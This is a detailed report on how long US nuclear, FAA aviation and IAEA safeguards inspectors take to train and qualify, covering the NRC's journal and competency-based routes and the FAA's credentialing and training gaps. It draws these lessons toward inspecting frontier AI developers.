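# How long it takes to qualify nuclear, aviation and safeguards inspectors, and what that implies for inspecting frontier AI

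## What inspectors do and when their training counts as finished

Government inspectors visit facilities to check whether the owners and operators are following the law. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects nuclear power plants, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspects airlines, repair stations, aircraft makers and pilots. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, an activity the agency calls safeguards. All three agencies recruit people who mostly have a technical degree or a trade already, then train them for months or years before they inspect on their own.

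A government that wanted to inspect the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would have to train similar inspectors. The three agencies have trained inspectors for decades, so their experience can suggest how long this takes. But their published figures are hard to compare, mostly because each agency defines "trained" differently.

### Three working days

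An NRC resident inspector is a federal employee whose office is inside a nuclear power plant. The agency first tried the arrangement in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and launched it formally in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every plant has at least two residents, and a December 2022 NRC backgrounder put the total at about 150.

A 2013 NRC picture booklet describes an inspector's day at a nuclear plant. After passing through the security checkpoint, the inspector goes to the control room to ask the operators what state the plant is in, attends the "plan of the day" meeting with plant officials, and reports the news to the NRC's regional office. Two inspectors cannot watch everything, so they rank the day's activities by their importance to safety and go to see the ones at the top. They might watch a test of an emergency pump, read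 the operators' logbook, or check the plant's corrective-action documents to see whether the staff fixed the problems they found. Plant workers can also bring the inspector their complaints about management, in person or anonymously.

At Clinton Power Station in Illinois, the two resident inspectors try to get into every room over a couple of weeks, and they also visit the night shift. WGLT's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant* describes a less routine event. One January the reactor abruptly shut itself down, and at first the inspectors didn't know why. The cause was a fault 17 miles away. Arsalan Muneeruddin, one of the two inspectors, trained as a nuclear engineer and told WGLT that the job makes him wish for an electrical engineering degree one day and a mechanical one the next.

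Inspection work at the NRC may soon change. CNN's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) describes a proposal in an internal NRC document to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, although officials said the cuts would spare the onsite inspectors. The agency also planned to merge its licensing and inspection teams by the end of September 2026, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

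Unlike the resident, FAA aviation safety inspectors have no fixed round. The National Research Council's *Staffing Standards for Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2007) counted more than 3,400 of them in the division that oversees flying and maintenance. One inspector might be responsible for several air taxi firms, some crop dusters and a flying school, while another might cover part of a single major airline. Jason Blair, who examines pilots on the FAA's behalf, described what several days might look like in AVweb's *The Tough Job of Being an FAA ASI*. The inspector supervises an examiner like Blair one day, responds to an accident the next, then reviews a corporate operator's manual, then gives a charter operator a check flight. There may also be a safety seminar in the evening.

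An aviation inspector at a repair station watches whether mechanics follow the required procedures, reads maintenance records and flight logs to see whether checks and overhauls happened on time, and uses a checklist to examine repaired aircraft for damage. These tasks come from My Next Move's *Aviation Inspectors*, a US career profile that covers several kinds of inspector.

Inspectors of large airlines work less directly with aircraft. The FAA's main representative for an airline's flight operations is the principal operations inspector, who has "full certificate authority" over the carrier and analyses the operations of large jet fleets, according to a 2026 vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site. In 2007, the National Research Council found that inspectors were already spending less time with individual pieces of equipment and more on an airline's programmes and processes,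 and that much of their evidence came from databases kept by the industry. The council pointed out that this takes different skills from on-site inspection, which means that the FAA's trainers were preparing people for a job whose required skills were changing.

An IAEA inspector's day begins with loading instruments into a vehicle and perhaps several hours of driving. *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector* (Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei) describes the inspection that follows. A team, usually of two to ten, clears security and agrees an agenda with the operator and the State's representatives. The inspectors check the facility's accounts of its nuclear material before they go near the material. They then put on protective clothing and work for four to six hours, carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment.

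In the afternoon, inspectors compare the accounts with what is physically there. Henriques's *A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* describes one route through a reactor site, from the seals on the reactor to the fresh fuel store, the spent fuel pool and then the safeguards cameras, often with an escort from the operator's staff. At the pool, an inspector on a bridge over the water identifies spent fuel assemblies through a special camera while a teammate checks them against the declared list. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with a cotton swipe, which a laboratory then tests for traces of nuclear material. In the evening, the team goes over the day with the facility's staff and divides up the report writing.

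Inspectors spend only part of the year in the field. In 2021, around 280 inspectors spent a total of just over 14,600 days there, or about 52 days each.

### Where the clock starts

The earliest possible starting point is the opening of the vacancy. The *time to hire* runs from then until the recruit's first day and includes the advertisement, the interviews, any background checks and the recruit's notice period, none of which is training. It should be reported separately, because an agency can shorten either its hiring or its training without changing the other.

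The second possible starting point is the first day at work. The NRC designed its basic programme so that recruits can begin training that day, according to its *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023). *Qualification time* runs from that day until the inspector is certified for the full scope of independent inspection.

Counting from the first course instead of the hiring date gives a shorter training time because it leaves out any wait for the course to begin. The IAEA has described its introductory course for new inspectors as a yearly event, so a recruit who arrives in the wrong month will have to wait unless the agency times its hiring to match.

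Even when training is counted from the same starting point, recruits begin with different amounts of experience. Most of the FAA's flight and maintenance inspectors must already be experienced and certificated pilots or mechanics when they join. The IAEA asks for a degree in science or engineering and experience in the nuclear field. The NRC takes former Navy reactor operators and people from industry, but it also takes some recruits straight from college. FAA recruits learned a good deal of what a young NRC recruit learns on the job before they joined. The NRC recognises such differences among its own recruits through *equivalency credit*, which exempts trainees from parts of the programme that earlier work or study already covered, so two people who join on the same day can have quite different amounts of training left.

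### Where the clock stops

The first supervised inspection is the earliest place to stop. By then the trainee has done enough classroom work to go into a facility, but an experienced inspector is there and carries the responsibility. This begins the most important part of *on-the-job training*, the structured practice of real inspection tasks under someone qualified, who signs each one off. (A *founding cohort*, meaning the first inspectors of a new regime, has an obvious difficulty at this point, since it has no qualified predecessors to do the signing.)

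The trainee then does a first limited-scope task alone, although "alone" can still mean under supervision. A *limited-scope inspection* covers some procedures, or parts of them, that a supervisor may assign to a partly trained inspector. Under the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), an inspector with basic certification may do this work only under "an appropriate degree of detailed supervision". The same document treats a trainee at the matching stage of the newer programme for resident inspectors as equivalent, but also as available for "independent inspection activity".

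The newer programme marks more clearly when a trainee can work independently. It uses *competency-based qualification*, in which trainees advance by demonstrating tasks to a standard and take few compulsory courses. Before a permanent posting, a branch chief or a qualified stand-in watches the trainee do routine inspection work at a plant and decides whether the trainee is ready to do it alone. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) calls this the site readiness assessment. Someone who passes becomes an apprentice resident, who does the basic daily tasks unsupervised and learns the harder ones from the senior resident. Passing the assessment is probably the best measure of when a new inspector starts to be useful.

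Training formally ends with *full qualification*, a certification that the inspector may independently carry out every inspection that belongs to the post. At the NRC, a trainee first completes a *qualification journal*, a list of courses, study and practice tasks that others must sign, and then goes before a *qualification board*, a panel that examines the trainee on realistic cases. A regional administrator or a director grants the certification on the board's recommendation. The inspector's independence is still limited, since the NRC's definition includes "routine oversight and supervision". Inspectors must also keep up *refresher training*, the recurring courses that maintain a qualification, or their qualification can lapse.

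Full qualification is the easiest of these points to compare because it leaves a dated certificate, though the comparison is still imperfect. The NRC requires staff who inspect reactors to complete their programme "within 24 months", but it does not specify in the rule when that period starts, and a maximum is a poor guide to the average. Even fully trained IAEA inspectors normally work in teams, so "independent" there means working without a supervisor rather than working alone.

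A reader could reasonably conclude that training an IAEA safeguards inspector takes three months, six months or a year, depending on when the training counts as finished. The introductory course lasts three months, according to the IAEA's account of it. According to an IAEA article about the inspectors' work, new recruits train and take tests for five or six months before they go to facilities, then do their first assignments under supervision, and keep a mentor for the whole first year. The two accounts date from different years, so the programme may have changed in between.

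Even a fully trained IAEA inspector cannot carry out inspections in a State until that State has accepted them individually, a step called *designation*. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes the clauses from the IAEA's model agreement, under which the Director General proposes each inspector in writing and the State has 30 days to accept or refuse.

The last point at which training might count as finished is when colleagues regard the new inspector as proficient and would send them to a difficult site without worrying. Employers and the public presumably care about this point most, but it is the hardest to date, and no certificate records it. An inspector can become proficient well after qualifying on paper, or in a different area from the one the paperwork indicates. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former instructor at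 the NRC's training centre describes a student, just out of college, who did very well in the course on boiling water reactors. The agency promptly posted the student to a plant with a pressurized water reactor, which is a different design.

The FAA has better numbers on this gap, though they are old. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the technical training of FAA inspectors and found that the agency mostly followed good management practice. But ARSA's *Survey Reveals Gaps in Inspector Training* reported that only slightly more than half of the working inspectors in the GAO's survey thought they had enough technical knowledge to do the job, and that fewer than half of FAA inspectors had completed at least 75% of the essential technical courses. ARSA, the trade association of the repair stations that the FAA inspects, had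 some interest in reporting bad news, but the figures came from the GAO's survey and the FAA's own data.

Fifteen years later, the GAO found that the FAA was still not regularly assessing gaps in its inspectors' competency (Werfelman, 2020, *GAO: FAA Needs Recurrent Assessments of Safety Workforce 'Competency Gaps'*). An agency that does not measure proficiency cannot report when a new inspector reaches it. This report therefore has to use full qualification as the common measure. Where an agency records when an inspector first does limited-scope work independently, the report uses that as a second, earlier measure.

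### Why these three

Nuclear, aviation and safeguards inspectors are reasonable comparisons for frontier AI inspectors because they are public officials, with legal powers and a duty of independence, who inspect technically complex facilities that belong to companies or States.

Inspectors at the three agencies have different kinds of power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC its authority to inspect, and the agency's resident inspectors can go anywhere in the plant at any time. Anyone who holds an FAA certificate, from an airline to a single mechanic, is subject to FAA surveillance, according to AviationPros' *Hello I'm From the FAA* (2007). An IAEA inspector's authority depends on an agreement signed by the inspected State, which may have the inspector accompanied throughout the inspection.

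All three agencies have to work to keep their inspectors independent. NRC resident inspectors live near the plant, often for years, so the agency moves them after seven years at most and makes them disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff. Muneeruddin says inspectors can be friendly with employees but can't be friends with them, so they can't go to dinner together. FAA inspectors have traditionally had to advise the firms they police. They also supervise *designees*, private individuals authorised to do some of the FAA's inspection work, and some people told Congress that commercial pressure might affect the designees' integrity. At the IAEA, the party under inspection has a say in who inspects it. An inspector at an AI company would face some version of these problems, whether based there permanently, covering several firms or visiting with a team.

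The comparison with frontier AI is uncertain mainly because nuclear, aviation and safeguards inspectors each check a mature technology against written standards. Frontier AI is changing quickly and has few settled standards, so an AI inspector's training may have to cover things that no existing programme teaches.

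## How the NRC trains a resident inspector

The NRC has two ways of training a resident inspector. On the older journal route, the trainee completes three qualification journals and then answers questions from a board. On the newer competency-based route, the trainee performs the job's tasks one at a time in front of a mentor, until the mentor is satisfied with all of them. The rules for both are in Inspection Manual Chapter 1245, and trainees on either route have 24 months to finish.

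The agency added the competency-based route to the chapter on 18 June 2025, as Appendix C17. It had revised neither document by 28 August 2026, according to the NRC's *Inspection Manual Table of Contents* (2026). The day before the appendix came out, Jeff Griffis, a branch chief in the agency's training division, told the NRC's commissioners that the competency-based route would be the "primary training path for all future Resident Inspectors" (transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity*, 2025).

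The NRC still uses the journal route for its other reactor inspectors, including specialists in fire protection and cybersecurity. Residents can also qualify that way, and most current residents presumably did.

### The journal route

Each of the three journals combines formal courses with individual study and, usually, on-the-job activities. The trainee collects a signature for each item.

The basic journal, Appendix A, introduces the agency, the inspector's role and the technology. A trainee who finishes it gets basic certification from their supervisor and can start limited-scope inspections. The NRC revises the journal fairly often. In April 2025 it replaced two Federal Emergency Management Agency courses with one of its own and added tasks on safety culture (how seriously a plant's managers and staff take safety), according to *Change Notice 25-007* (2025).

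Appendix B covers what every inspector needs, whatever their speciality. The NRC's *General Proficiency–Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) includes activities on a plant's quality assurance programme, its system for correcting problems, and safety culture. The trainee also observes an emergency drill.

Residents then complete Appendix C1, the NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023). Much of it is about deciding whether a plant's equipment is fit for use. Trainees study the federal regulations, the technical specifications (the operating limits in a plant's licence) and operability, meaning whether a piece of equipment can still do its safety job. The journal also includes four scenarios on the significance determination process, the agency's method for grading how serious a problem is.

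Trainees take the courses in a fixed order, basic ones first, and only headquarters can approve an exception. They must attend every part of a course, and the pass mark for most exams is 70%. Someone who fails can study again and resit. One online course, Power Plant Engineering, takes 72 hours, but since 2025 staff who already know the material have been able to take a two-hour exam instead.

After finishing the journals, the trainee goes before a qualification board of at least three members, and the session usually takes about two hours. The NRC tells board members to describe situations at a plant and find out what the trainee would do as an inspector. It also tells them to ask few technical questions and not to test recall of facts. The agency recommends a mock board beforehand.

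The board can recommend full qualification, sometimes after the trainee has looked up a few answers. If it finds weaknesses, it lists them in writing, and the trainee works on them before a second examination. It can also recommend against a second attempt if it thinks more training wouldn't help. The chair reports significant weaknesses to headquarters within 30 days, without naming the trainee, so the agency can monitor whether its training works.

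In 2016 the NRC reviewed its inspector training, and two years later it adopted some of the review's recommendations. It encouraged supervisors to give trainees credit for what they already knew and to let colleagues with current knowledge of a subject sign off on the work. Presumably, trainees had been repeating things they knew and waiting for busy supervisors to sign their journals.

### The competency-based route

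To design the newer route, the NRC asked two focus groups of high-performing senior residents and recently qualified residents what a resident inspector does. The groups identified the tasks that the job depends on, then compared them with the agency's existing list of inspector competencies to make sure nothing was missing.

The resulting program has 31 tasks in three phases. The expected lengths below come from the NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025), and the other details come from Appendix C17 and the chapter itself.

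| Phase | Tasks | Expected length | Where the trainee works | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | 6 | "a few weeks" | Mainly the regional office, with a first visit to a plant | The last of the six tasks |
| Basic | 10 | "several months" | On visits to plants, under direct supervision | Site readiness assessment |
| Apprentice | 15 | Not stated | Posted to a plant | Final board |

In the preparatory Fundamental phase, trainees get a hard hat that fits and complete the radiation and security training they need to enter a plant unescorted. They also learn to refer journalists to the press officer and to recognise an allegation, such as a worker's report that a manager has ignored a safety problem.

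In the Basic phase, trainees learn the resident's daily routine of attending meetings and reading logbooks and problem reports. In each, they have to pick out what an inspector should follow up and decide whom to ask about it.

The Apprentice phase repeats many of the same tasks at a harder level and adds new ones, such as calming a heated conversation with plant managers. Apprentices are also supposed to observe refuelling, heavy lifts and the restart of the reactor, which happen around an outage, when the reactor is shut down. Outages come every year or two, so the NRC requires these activities only "when practical" and lets the senior resident and the branch chief help choose which ones an apprentice must complete.

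Trainees do not have to complete the phases strictly in order. They can get credit for an Apprentice task done during a Basic visit if their mentor thinks they are capable of it.

Trainees must take only four courses: the full series on their type of reactor, a self-study course on site access, a workshop on finding the root causes of incidents, and an introduction to probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how likely an accident is. The NRC's other courses are optional, although a supervisor can require one if a trainee has an obvious gap.

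Trainees decide how to prepare for each task, with help from a mentor. When they think they can do the task alone, they ask for an assessment. The mentor watches, judges each requirement as "met standards" or "not ready yet", and records what they saw and why they reached that verdict. There are no marks and no fixed number of practice attempts. A former reactor operator might ask for an assessment almost immediately, while a new graduate might practise for weeks first.

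This makes the mentors important, since they both teach the trainees and assess them. The NRC wants mentors to be highly skilled inspectors and tells its regional managers to give them enough time away from their own inspections. Mentors should also travel to reactor sites with their trainees, so that the trainees don't disrupt the plant's work. The agency has therefore replaced some classroom time with the time of highly skilled inspectors, which may be scarcer. To keep standards consistent between mentors, the agency gives them shared notes on how to teach and assess each task.

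The Basic phase ends with the site readiness assessment. The trainee leads the branch chief on a tour of the plant, explaining what the important systems do and where people would go in an emergency. The trainee also reviews the company's documents, prepares and carries out an inspection, and shows that they can talk to managers and staff professionally. They must also take an allegation properly, which includes persisting enough to get the person's contact details while protecting that person's identity. The assessor can ask about anything, but must base the decision on what the trainee does in these real or simulated situations.

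### Learning to write up a finding

The same task comes up throughout the competency-based route. An inspector who notices a problem at a plant has to decide whether it breaks a rule and how much it matters, then justify the conclusion in writing well enough that it holds up if the company disputes it.

The trainee first accompanies a qualified inspector to watch and discuss an *inspection sample*, a single check of the kind an NRC procedure calls for. They then prepare their own sample by working out which documents to read and which of the company's staff to talk to. They complete samples for two or three different procedures while a qualified inspector observes.

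Suppose one of these samples is a test of an emergency pump, and the trainee sees a mechanic skip a step. The trainee has to identify the *performance deficiency*, roughly what the company should have done and didn't. They use the NRC's screening process to establish what kind of deficiency it is. They also look for a *cross-cutting aspect*, a wider weakness that may have contributed, such as a habit of not following procedures. Finally, they draft the entry for the inspection report and explain their recommendation to the mentor. If a trainee hasn't found a problem, the mentor supplies one.

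A "met standards" rating here covers only the Basic version of the task. At the site readiness assessment, the branch chief also checks the skill by observing whether the trainee can spot a potential concern and plan a follow-up in proportion to the risk.

As an apprentice, the trainee repeats the task with much more practice. They talk through five to eight issues and write up another two to four, with feedback. The examples must cover different areas of safety and include minor issues as well as findings or violations. The apprentice also learns to work with the NRC's risk analysts on issues that might rank above "green", the lowest grade of significance, using live cases from any reactor in the country. They read the company's record of the problem to check that it describes the inspector's concern accurately. The mentor then assesses the task again and records the verdict and the reasons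 for it in the NRC's online training system.

The final board gives the apprentice an issue to screen, then changes some of the details and asks whether the result would be different. Someone who has learned the steps without understanding them should struggle to answer.

### The final board

Besides the issue, the board covers an emergency, an allegation and a question of ethics or misconduct. The apprentice receives the scenarios and any material needed 30 to 45 days ahead, and prepares a presentation on each scenario. Board members get the same scenarios two weeks ahead to plan their questions. The apprentice has time to get a good deal of help from colleagues, which is presumably one reason the board changes the details.

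In the simulated emergency, the apprentice goes to the control room, works out what is happening and calls the NRC's operations officer at headquarters with enough information for managers to decide how the agency should respond. The apprentice also checks whether the company has classified the emergency correctly, and afterwards gives a spoken summary of what happened and what the NRC should do next. Apprentices can do this on a simulator during their reactor course.

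The examination board has at least three members, who should be current or former power reactor inspectors. A branch chief other than the apprentice's supervisor chairs it. The examination typically takes two to three hours, and the NRC allows it to be spread over several days with different assessors.

Each member judges the apprentice separately before they discuss the result. They recommend full qualification if the apprentice has met every standard. Otherwise they name the areas that need work, and the apprentice goes back to practising. If they find the apprentice "not ready yet" a second time, the supervisor has to ask the personnel office for guidance.

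Very little of this directly tests engineering knowledge, which an apprentice mostly demonstrates in the reactor course. The board concentrates on judgement and communication. Boards on the journal route have a similar emphasis, so the NRC evidently thinks a new inspector is more likely to mishandle a problem than misunderstand the machinery.

### What an apprentice may do alone

The NRC's documents differ on how independently an apprentice may work. Under Chapter 1245, apprentices do the daily round unsupervised. But the *General Overview*, an attachment to the chapter issued on the same day, allows someone who has finished the Basic phase to do only limited-scope work under detailed supervision.

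The attachment's wording is almost the same as the chapter's definition of basic certification on the journal route, so the NRC may simply have copied it across. The attachment also isn't as strict as that sentence sounds, because the NRC goes on to list activities that a trainee at this stage should carry out independently. They include:

- responding to events at the plant
- walking through the control room to check its condition
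- entering areas with radiation controls
- choosing what to inspect on the basis of risk
- entering security areas such as the alarm stations.

Trainees at this stage still need supervision to conduct inspections and to process violations and allegations. By the end of the Apprentice phase they should need only "minimal supervision" for inspections and violations.

Most likely, an apprentice does the daily round alone, while someone more experienced checks any work that could lead to a formal finding against the company. The senior resident usually works at the same plant, so help is close by.

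### How long it takes

The NRC's best published measurement comes from its pilot of the competency-based route. Griffis told the commissioners that trainees in the pilot reached basic qualification 24% sooner, saving about 1.7 months on average. These figures imply that the time to basic qualification fell from about seven months to a little under five and a half. Griffis attributed the improvement to trainees spending more time in plants and on the job.

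The pilot result is encouraging but not very strong evidence. Griffis didn't give the number of trainees or describe their backgrounds. He said the approach is especially quick for people who have industry experience or are moving from another NRC job, so a more experienced group of trainees could explain part of the difference. The two routes also have somewhat different requirements for basic qualification. On the journal route, a supervisor certifies that the trainee has completed the basic journal, whereas a trainee on the competency-based route has to pass the site readiness assessment.

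The NRC does not appear to have published results on how long trainees take to qualify fully through the competency-based route, and it may be too early to have any. By June 2025, the agency had enrolled 20 new residents after the pilot. A trainee who started that month would have until about June 2027 to qualify under the 24-month limit.

Until 2025, the NRC's offices ran their own qualification programmes and tracked them in different ways, and the agency had no complete list of who was qualified to do what. In June 2025 it began to track every programme centrally, including the date of each sign-off. Angela Randall, a senior management analyst, told the commissioners that the NRC could now measure how long its staff take to become proficient.

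For now, a reasonable estimate is about half a year before a new resident takes up a post at a plant, and up to two years in total to qualify fully. The half-year figure is based on the pilot. The two-year figure is a deadline, so some trainees will finish well before it and others may miss it.

### Staying qualified and changing plants

Some kinds of inspection require training beyond full qualification. Mohammed Shuaibi, deputy administrator of one of the NRC's four regions, told the commissioners that training for in-service inspection, which includes examining welds and steam generator tubes for damage, often takes years. His region is working on a two-tier version so that inspectors who only need to oversee the simpler examinations can qualify sooner.

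Inspectors must also keep their qualification current. Refresher training covers important tasks that are difficult and infrequent, and areas where inspectors have performed poorly. A separate appendix, the NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2022, revised June 2025), sets the requirements for each type of inspector. Randall described the training to stay qualified as annual, and the agency now sends reminders automatically. An inspector whose qualification has lapsed must meet the appendix's conditions before inspecting independently again.

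Inspectors may need further training whenever the NRC changes its procedures, and it changed many of them in 2026. Between the end of April and early June, it reissued its instructions for screening problems, grading their significance and monitoring the state of a plant. A new edition of the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), which sets out the policy for inspecting operating reactors, took effect on 1 July. Appendix C17 didn't change, probably because it requires trainees to show they can use the current procedures and doesn't repeat what is in them.

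The 40% cut in inspection hours that CNN reported could harm training even if it spares the resident inspectors. Trainees learn by accompanying qualified inspectors and then inspecting under observation. With fewer inspections, they would have fewer chances to do either.

A resident who moves to a plant with a different type of reactor must take the course for that type. The NRC requires operations inspectors to do this as soon as feasible and within two years of the move. It introduced the deadline in 2005, after its Inspector General recommended it. Two years is a long time to allow, because an inspector could spend most of it at a plant whose design they have never formally studied.

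Similarly, a new trainee on the competency-based route may start doing the daily round alone before finishing the course on that type of reactor, because the course belongs to the Apprentice phase, which normally begins after the site readiness assessment. The assessor will have seen the trainee identify the plant's important systems and explain what they do, which should catch anyone who is badly unprepared. Still, the NRC is accepting some risk to get trainees into plants earlier.

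In 2025 the NRC raised the limit on a resident's posting at one plant from seven years to ten, because it was having trouble filling the posts. That year it advertised for senior residents at seven sites at once, and by June it had filled five of the positions. Longer postings reduce retraining and keep inspectors at plants they know well. They also give inspectors up to three more years to become friends with the people they inspect, which could weaken their independence.

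## How the FAA trains an aviation safety inspector

The FAA hires people who already know aviation and aims to train them as inspectors in about a year. New inspectors take courses, many of them at the FAA Academy in Oklahoma City, and learn the job's tasks one by one from a certified trainer. They then receive a credential for official inspection work. Technical training on particular aircraft and equipment continues throughout their careers, and companies the FAA regulates provide some of it.

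### What recruits must already know

Most inspectors work for the FAA's Flight Standards Service, which oversees flying and maintenance. Far fewer work for the Aircraft Certification Service, which oversees manufacturers. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the FAA had 1,616 non-supervisory inspectors for general aviation, 980 for air carriers and 251 for manufacturing, according to its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* for 2026. Air carrier inspectors oversee airlines and similar operators, while general aviation inspectors oversee air taxis, private pilots, flight instructors and many others.

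Inspectors also specialise by subject. Operations inspectors deal with pilots and flying. Airworthiness inspectors check that aircraft are fit to fly, and specialise in either maintenance or avionics (an aircraft's electronics). The table shows what the FAA expects of recruits in each specialty, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005).

| Specialty | What the inspector checks | What the recruit needs first |
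|---|---|---|
| Operations | Pilots, their training and the operator's flying | Pilot licences for specific makes and models of aircraft |
| Maintenance | Mechanics, repair stations and maintenance programmes | Certificates to repair airframes and engines |
| Avionics | Electronic systems and the technicians who service them | Extensive experience servicing avionics, including radar |
| Manufacturing | Factories, prototypes and parts | Experience in industrial technologies |
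| Cabin safety | Emergency equipment and other cabin requirements | Extensive experience of cabin safety procedures |

The Office of Personnel Management, which handles hiring policy for the US government, sets the minimum qualifications. Recruits are often well into a first career. Across the FAA's aviation safety staff, including engineers and support workers, the average age at hiring is 46.

In fiscal year 2024 the FAA relaxed a medical requirement because it was struggling to fill operations posts. For posts that don't involve operating an aircraft, it began to recruit experienced pilots who no longer held a second-class medical certificate, the health clearance for commercial flying. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Workforce Plan* for 2025 describes these posts as "extremely difficult to fill".

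Recruits can also get equivalency credit for some technical courses. They can't use earlier experience to skip the courses every new inspector must take, since few recruits have worked for a regulator before.

### The first year

Flight Standards requires new inspectors to complete an average of about 168 hours of online training and 448 hours of classroom training in their first 12 months, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020). That is about 15 weeks of full-time study.

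The early courses cover what most inspectors need, such as aviation regulations, the FAA's software, and how to inspect and investigate. FAA instructors teach most of these at the Academy. Other courses depend on the inspector's specialty and might cover maintenance programmes for small aircraft or how airlines manage safety. Operations inspectors also train in flight simulators.

Every new Flight Standards inspector must also complete on-the-job training, which has three steps for each task. To learn to inspect an aircraft cabin, for instance, a trainee first finds out what the inspection involves, perhaps by taking a course, then watches another inspector do it, and finally inspects a cabin independently. Certified trainers run the programme, and Flight Standards records each trainee's plan and progress in a database.

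After the courses and on-the-job training, a manager reviews the inspector's training records and, if they are complete, issues a credential called Form 110A, which shows that the inspector is qualified for official duties. The GAO does not describe a final examination like the NRC's board, so the manager seems to rely mostly on the trainers' judgement that the inspector can do each task.

Training in Aircraft Certification is less uniform. New inspectors must take about 100 hours of introductory courses within 24 months, as well as courses for their specialty. In 2020 the service had no compulsory on-the-job training, although local managers could arrange some informally. Officials were considering a standard programme, partly because informal training didn't give them good national data on how much practice inspectors were getting.

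### How long it takes

The FAA's published figures range from one week to two years because they cover different parts of the training.

| Figure | Where it starts | Where it stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 weeks | Initial technical training | End of the initial courses | FAA, 2025 and 2026 plans |
| About 616 hours | First day at work | End of the required courses, within 12 months | GAO, on Flight Standards |
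| One year | First day at work | Independent work | A district office official, to the GAO |
| 24 months | First day at work | Deadline for about 100 hours of introductory courses | GAO, on Aircraft Certification |

The first two figures are slightly inconsistent. If new Flight Standards inspectors average 616 hours of courses, many must need more than the 15-week maximum in the workforce plans. The plans may leave out some of the online training, since the classroom hours alone come to about 11 weeks. Flight Standards was also revising its courses for new inspectors in 2020 and may have shortened them.

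The one-year figure is the closest of these to qualification time as this report defines it, but it is weak evidence. One official described it as the programme's goal, and the GAO didn't measure how many inspectors met it. Neither workforce plan includes a time to full performance. The FAA probably has relevant data, because its analysts research "training times for employees at different experience levels" when they forecast how many inspectors it needs.

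If the one-year goal is realistic, new Flight Standards inspectors spend a bit less than a third of the year on courses. The other eight months or so have to cover on-the-job training, leave and any wait for a place on a course. An inspector who finished the courses quickly could still take a year to qualify if trainers were busy or the right inspections didn't come up.

### Qualifying one task at a time

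Trainees learn each task separately, so a supervisor can see from the training record what they still need to practise. For example, a trainee might have inspected several cabins but only watched a refuelling. A single final certification would show only whether the trainee had qualified, although a final examination can test how well someone handles several tasks at once.

The credential comes only at the end of training, so a trainee with unfinished tasks can keep practising but shouldn't yet do official inspections alone. If managers apply that rule strictly, a trainee who masters half the tasks early must still finish the rest before inspecting alone.

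An inspector who has the credential may not have finished technical training. Flight Standards told the GAO in 2005 that its inspectors train throughout their careers. They may also change specialty or start inspecting an unfamiliar aircraft. In the GAO's survey of inspectors that year, 37 wrote that they had inspected aircraft or components on which they had no training.

The FAA's training records also showed that only 20% of air carrier avionics inspectors had completed at least three-quarters of the technical courses the FAA considered essential for them, compared with 69% of general aviation operations inspectors. The GAO reported the share for all inspectors as "over half" in its summary but as 46% in its table.

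These numbers probably understate how prepared inspectors were. More than a quarter had worked at the FAA for under five years, and the FAA had drawn up its lists of essential courses only recently. The records also didn't always show when an inspector had received credit for earlier experience. Still, a credentialed inspector could evidently have a lot of technical training left to do.

Flight Standards inspectors must also take refresher training, generally every three to five years. For example, airworthiness inspectors at airlines take courses on spotting unapproved parts and on emergency evacuation equipment. Some inspectors need training more often. In 2005, operations inspectors had to do flight training every year.

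### The dispute over technical knowledge

The crash of ValuJet flight 592 in 1996 revealed weaknesses in how the FAA inspected airlines, and the agency began to change its approach. Inspectors had mostly relied on their own expertise to spot-check aircraft and maintenance. Under the new approach, called system safety, they analyse data to find an airline's biggest risks, then check whether the airline has systems to control them. FAA managers decided that inspectors' most serious gaps were in skills such as risk assessment and data analysis, but many inspectors thought they needed more technical training.

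GAO (2005) surveyed 496 of the FAA's 2,989 front-line inspectors and received 392 replies. About half of inspectors thought they had enough technical knowledge for their jobs, as ARSA reported, but the share was 78% in cabin safety and only about a third in air carrier avionics. Avionics changes faster than most other parts of an aircraft, and those inspectors were already taking the most technical courses.

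Among the inspectors who thought they knew enough, 80% said their previous careers had contributed a great deal to that knowledge, while only 25% said the same about technical training from FAA instructors. That supports the FAA's policy of hiring experienced people but reflects less well on its training. Surprisingly, inspectors who had recently left the industry were no more confident than those who had left long ago.

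FAA officials told the GAO that inspectors would always want more training and that many hadn't accepted the move to system safety. They said an inspector needs to know enough to ask good questions and recognise a potential problem, but doesn't need to be fully proficient with every aircraft. Seven of ten outside experts thought the technical courses covered the necessary subjects. Of 23 airline representatives, 19 thought inspectors had enough technical knowledge to at least a moderate extent. Airlines see inspectors at work, but they may have reasons not to want more demanding ones.

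The FAA hadn't properly established that its inspectors had enough technical knowledge. Flight Standards had compared its workforce's skills with those it would need over the next five years, and concluded that there were critical gaps in every skill except technical proficiency. But it couldn't find the documentation for that analysis when the GAO asked. It also hadn't yet worked out which technical skills each type of inspector needed.

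The inspectors' complaint about timing is particularly hard to dismiss, because even if they only need to know enough to ask good questions, they need to know it before the inspection. According to *GAO Report on FAA Inspector Training Cites Deficiencies, Solutions*, a statement by the inspectors' union, PASS, only about 23% of inspectors said they always or frequently received technical training on equipment before they were due to inspect it. Another 43% said this happened rarely or never.

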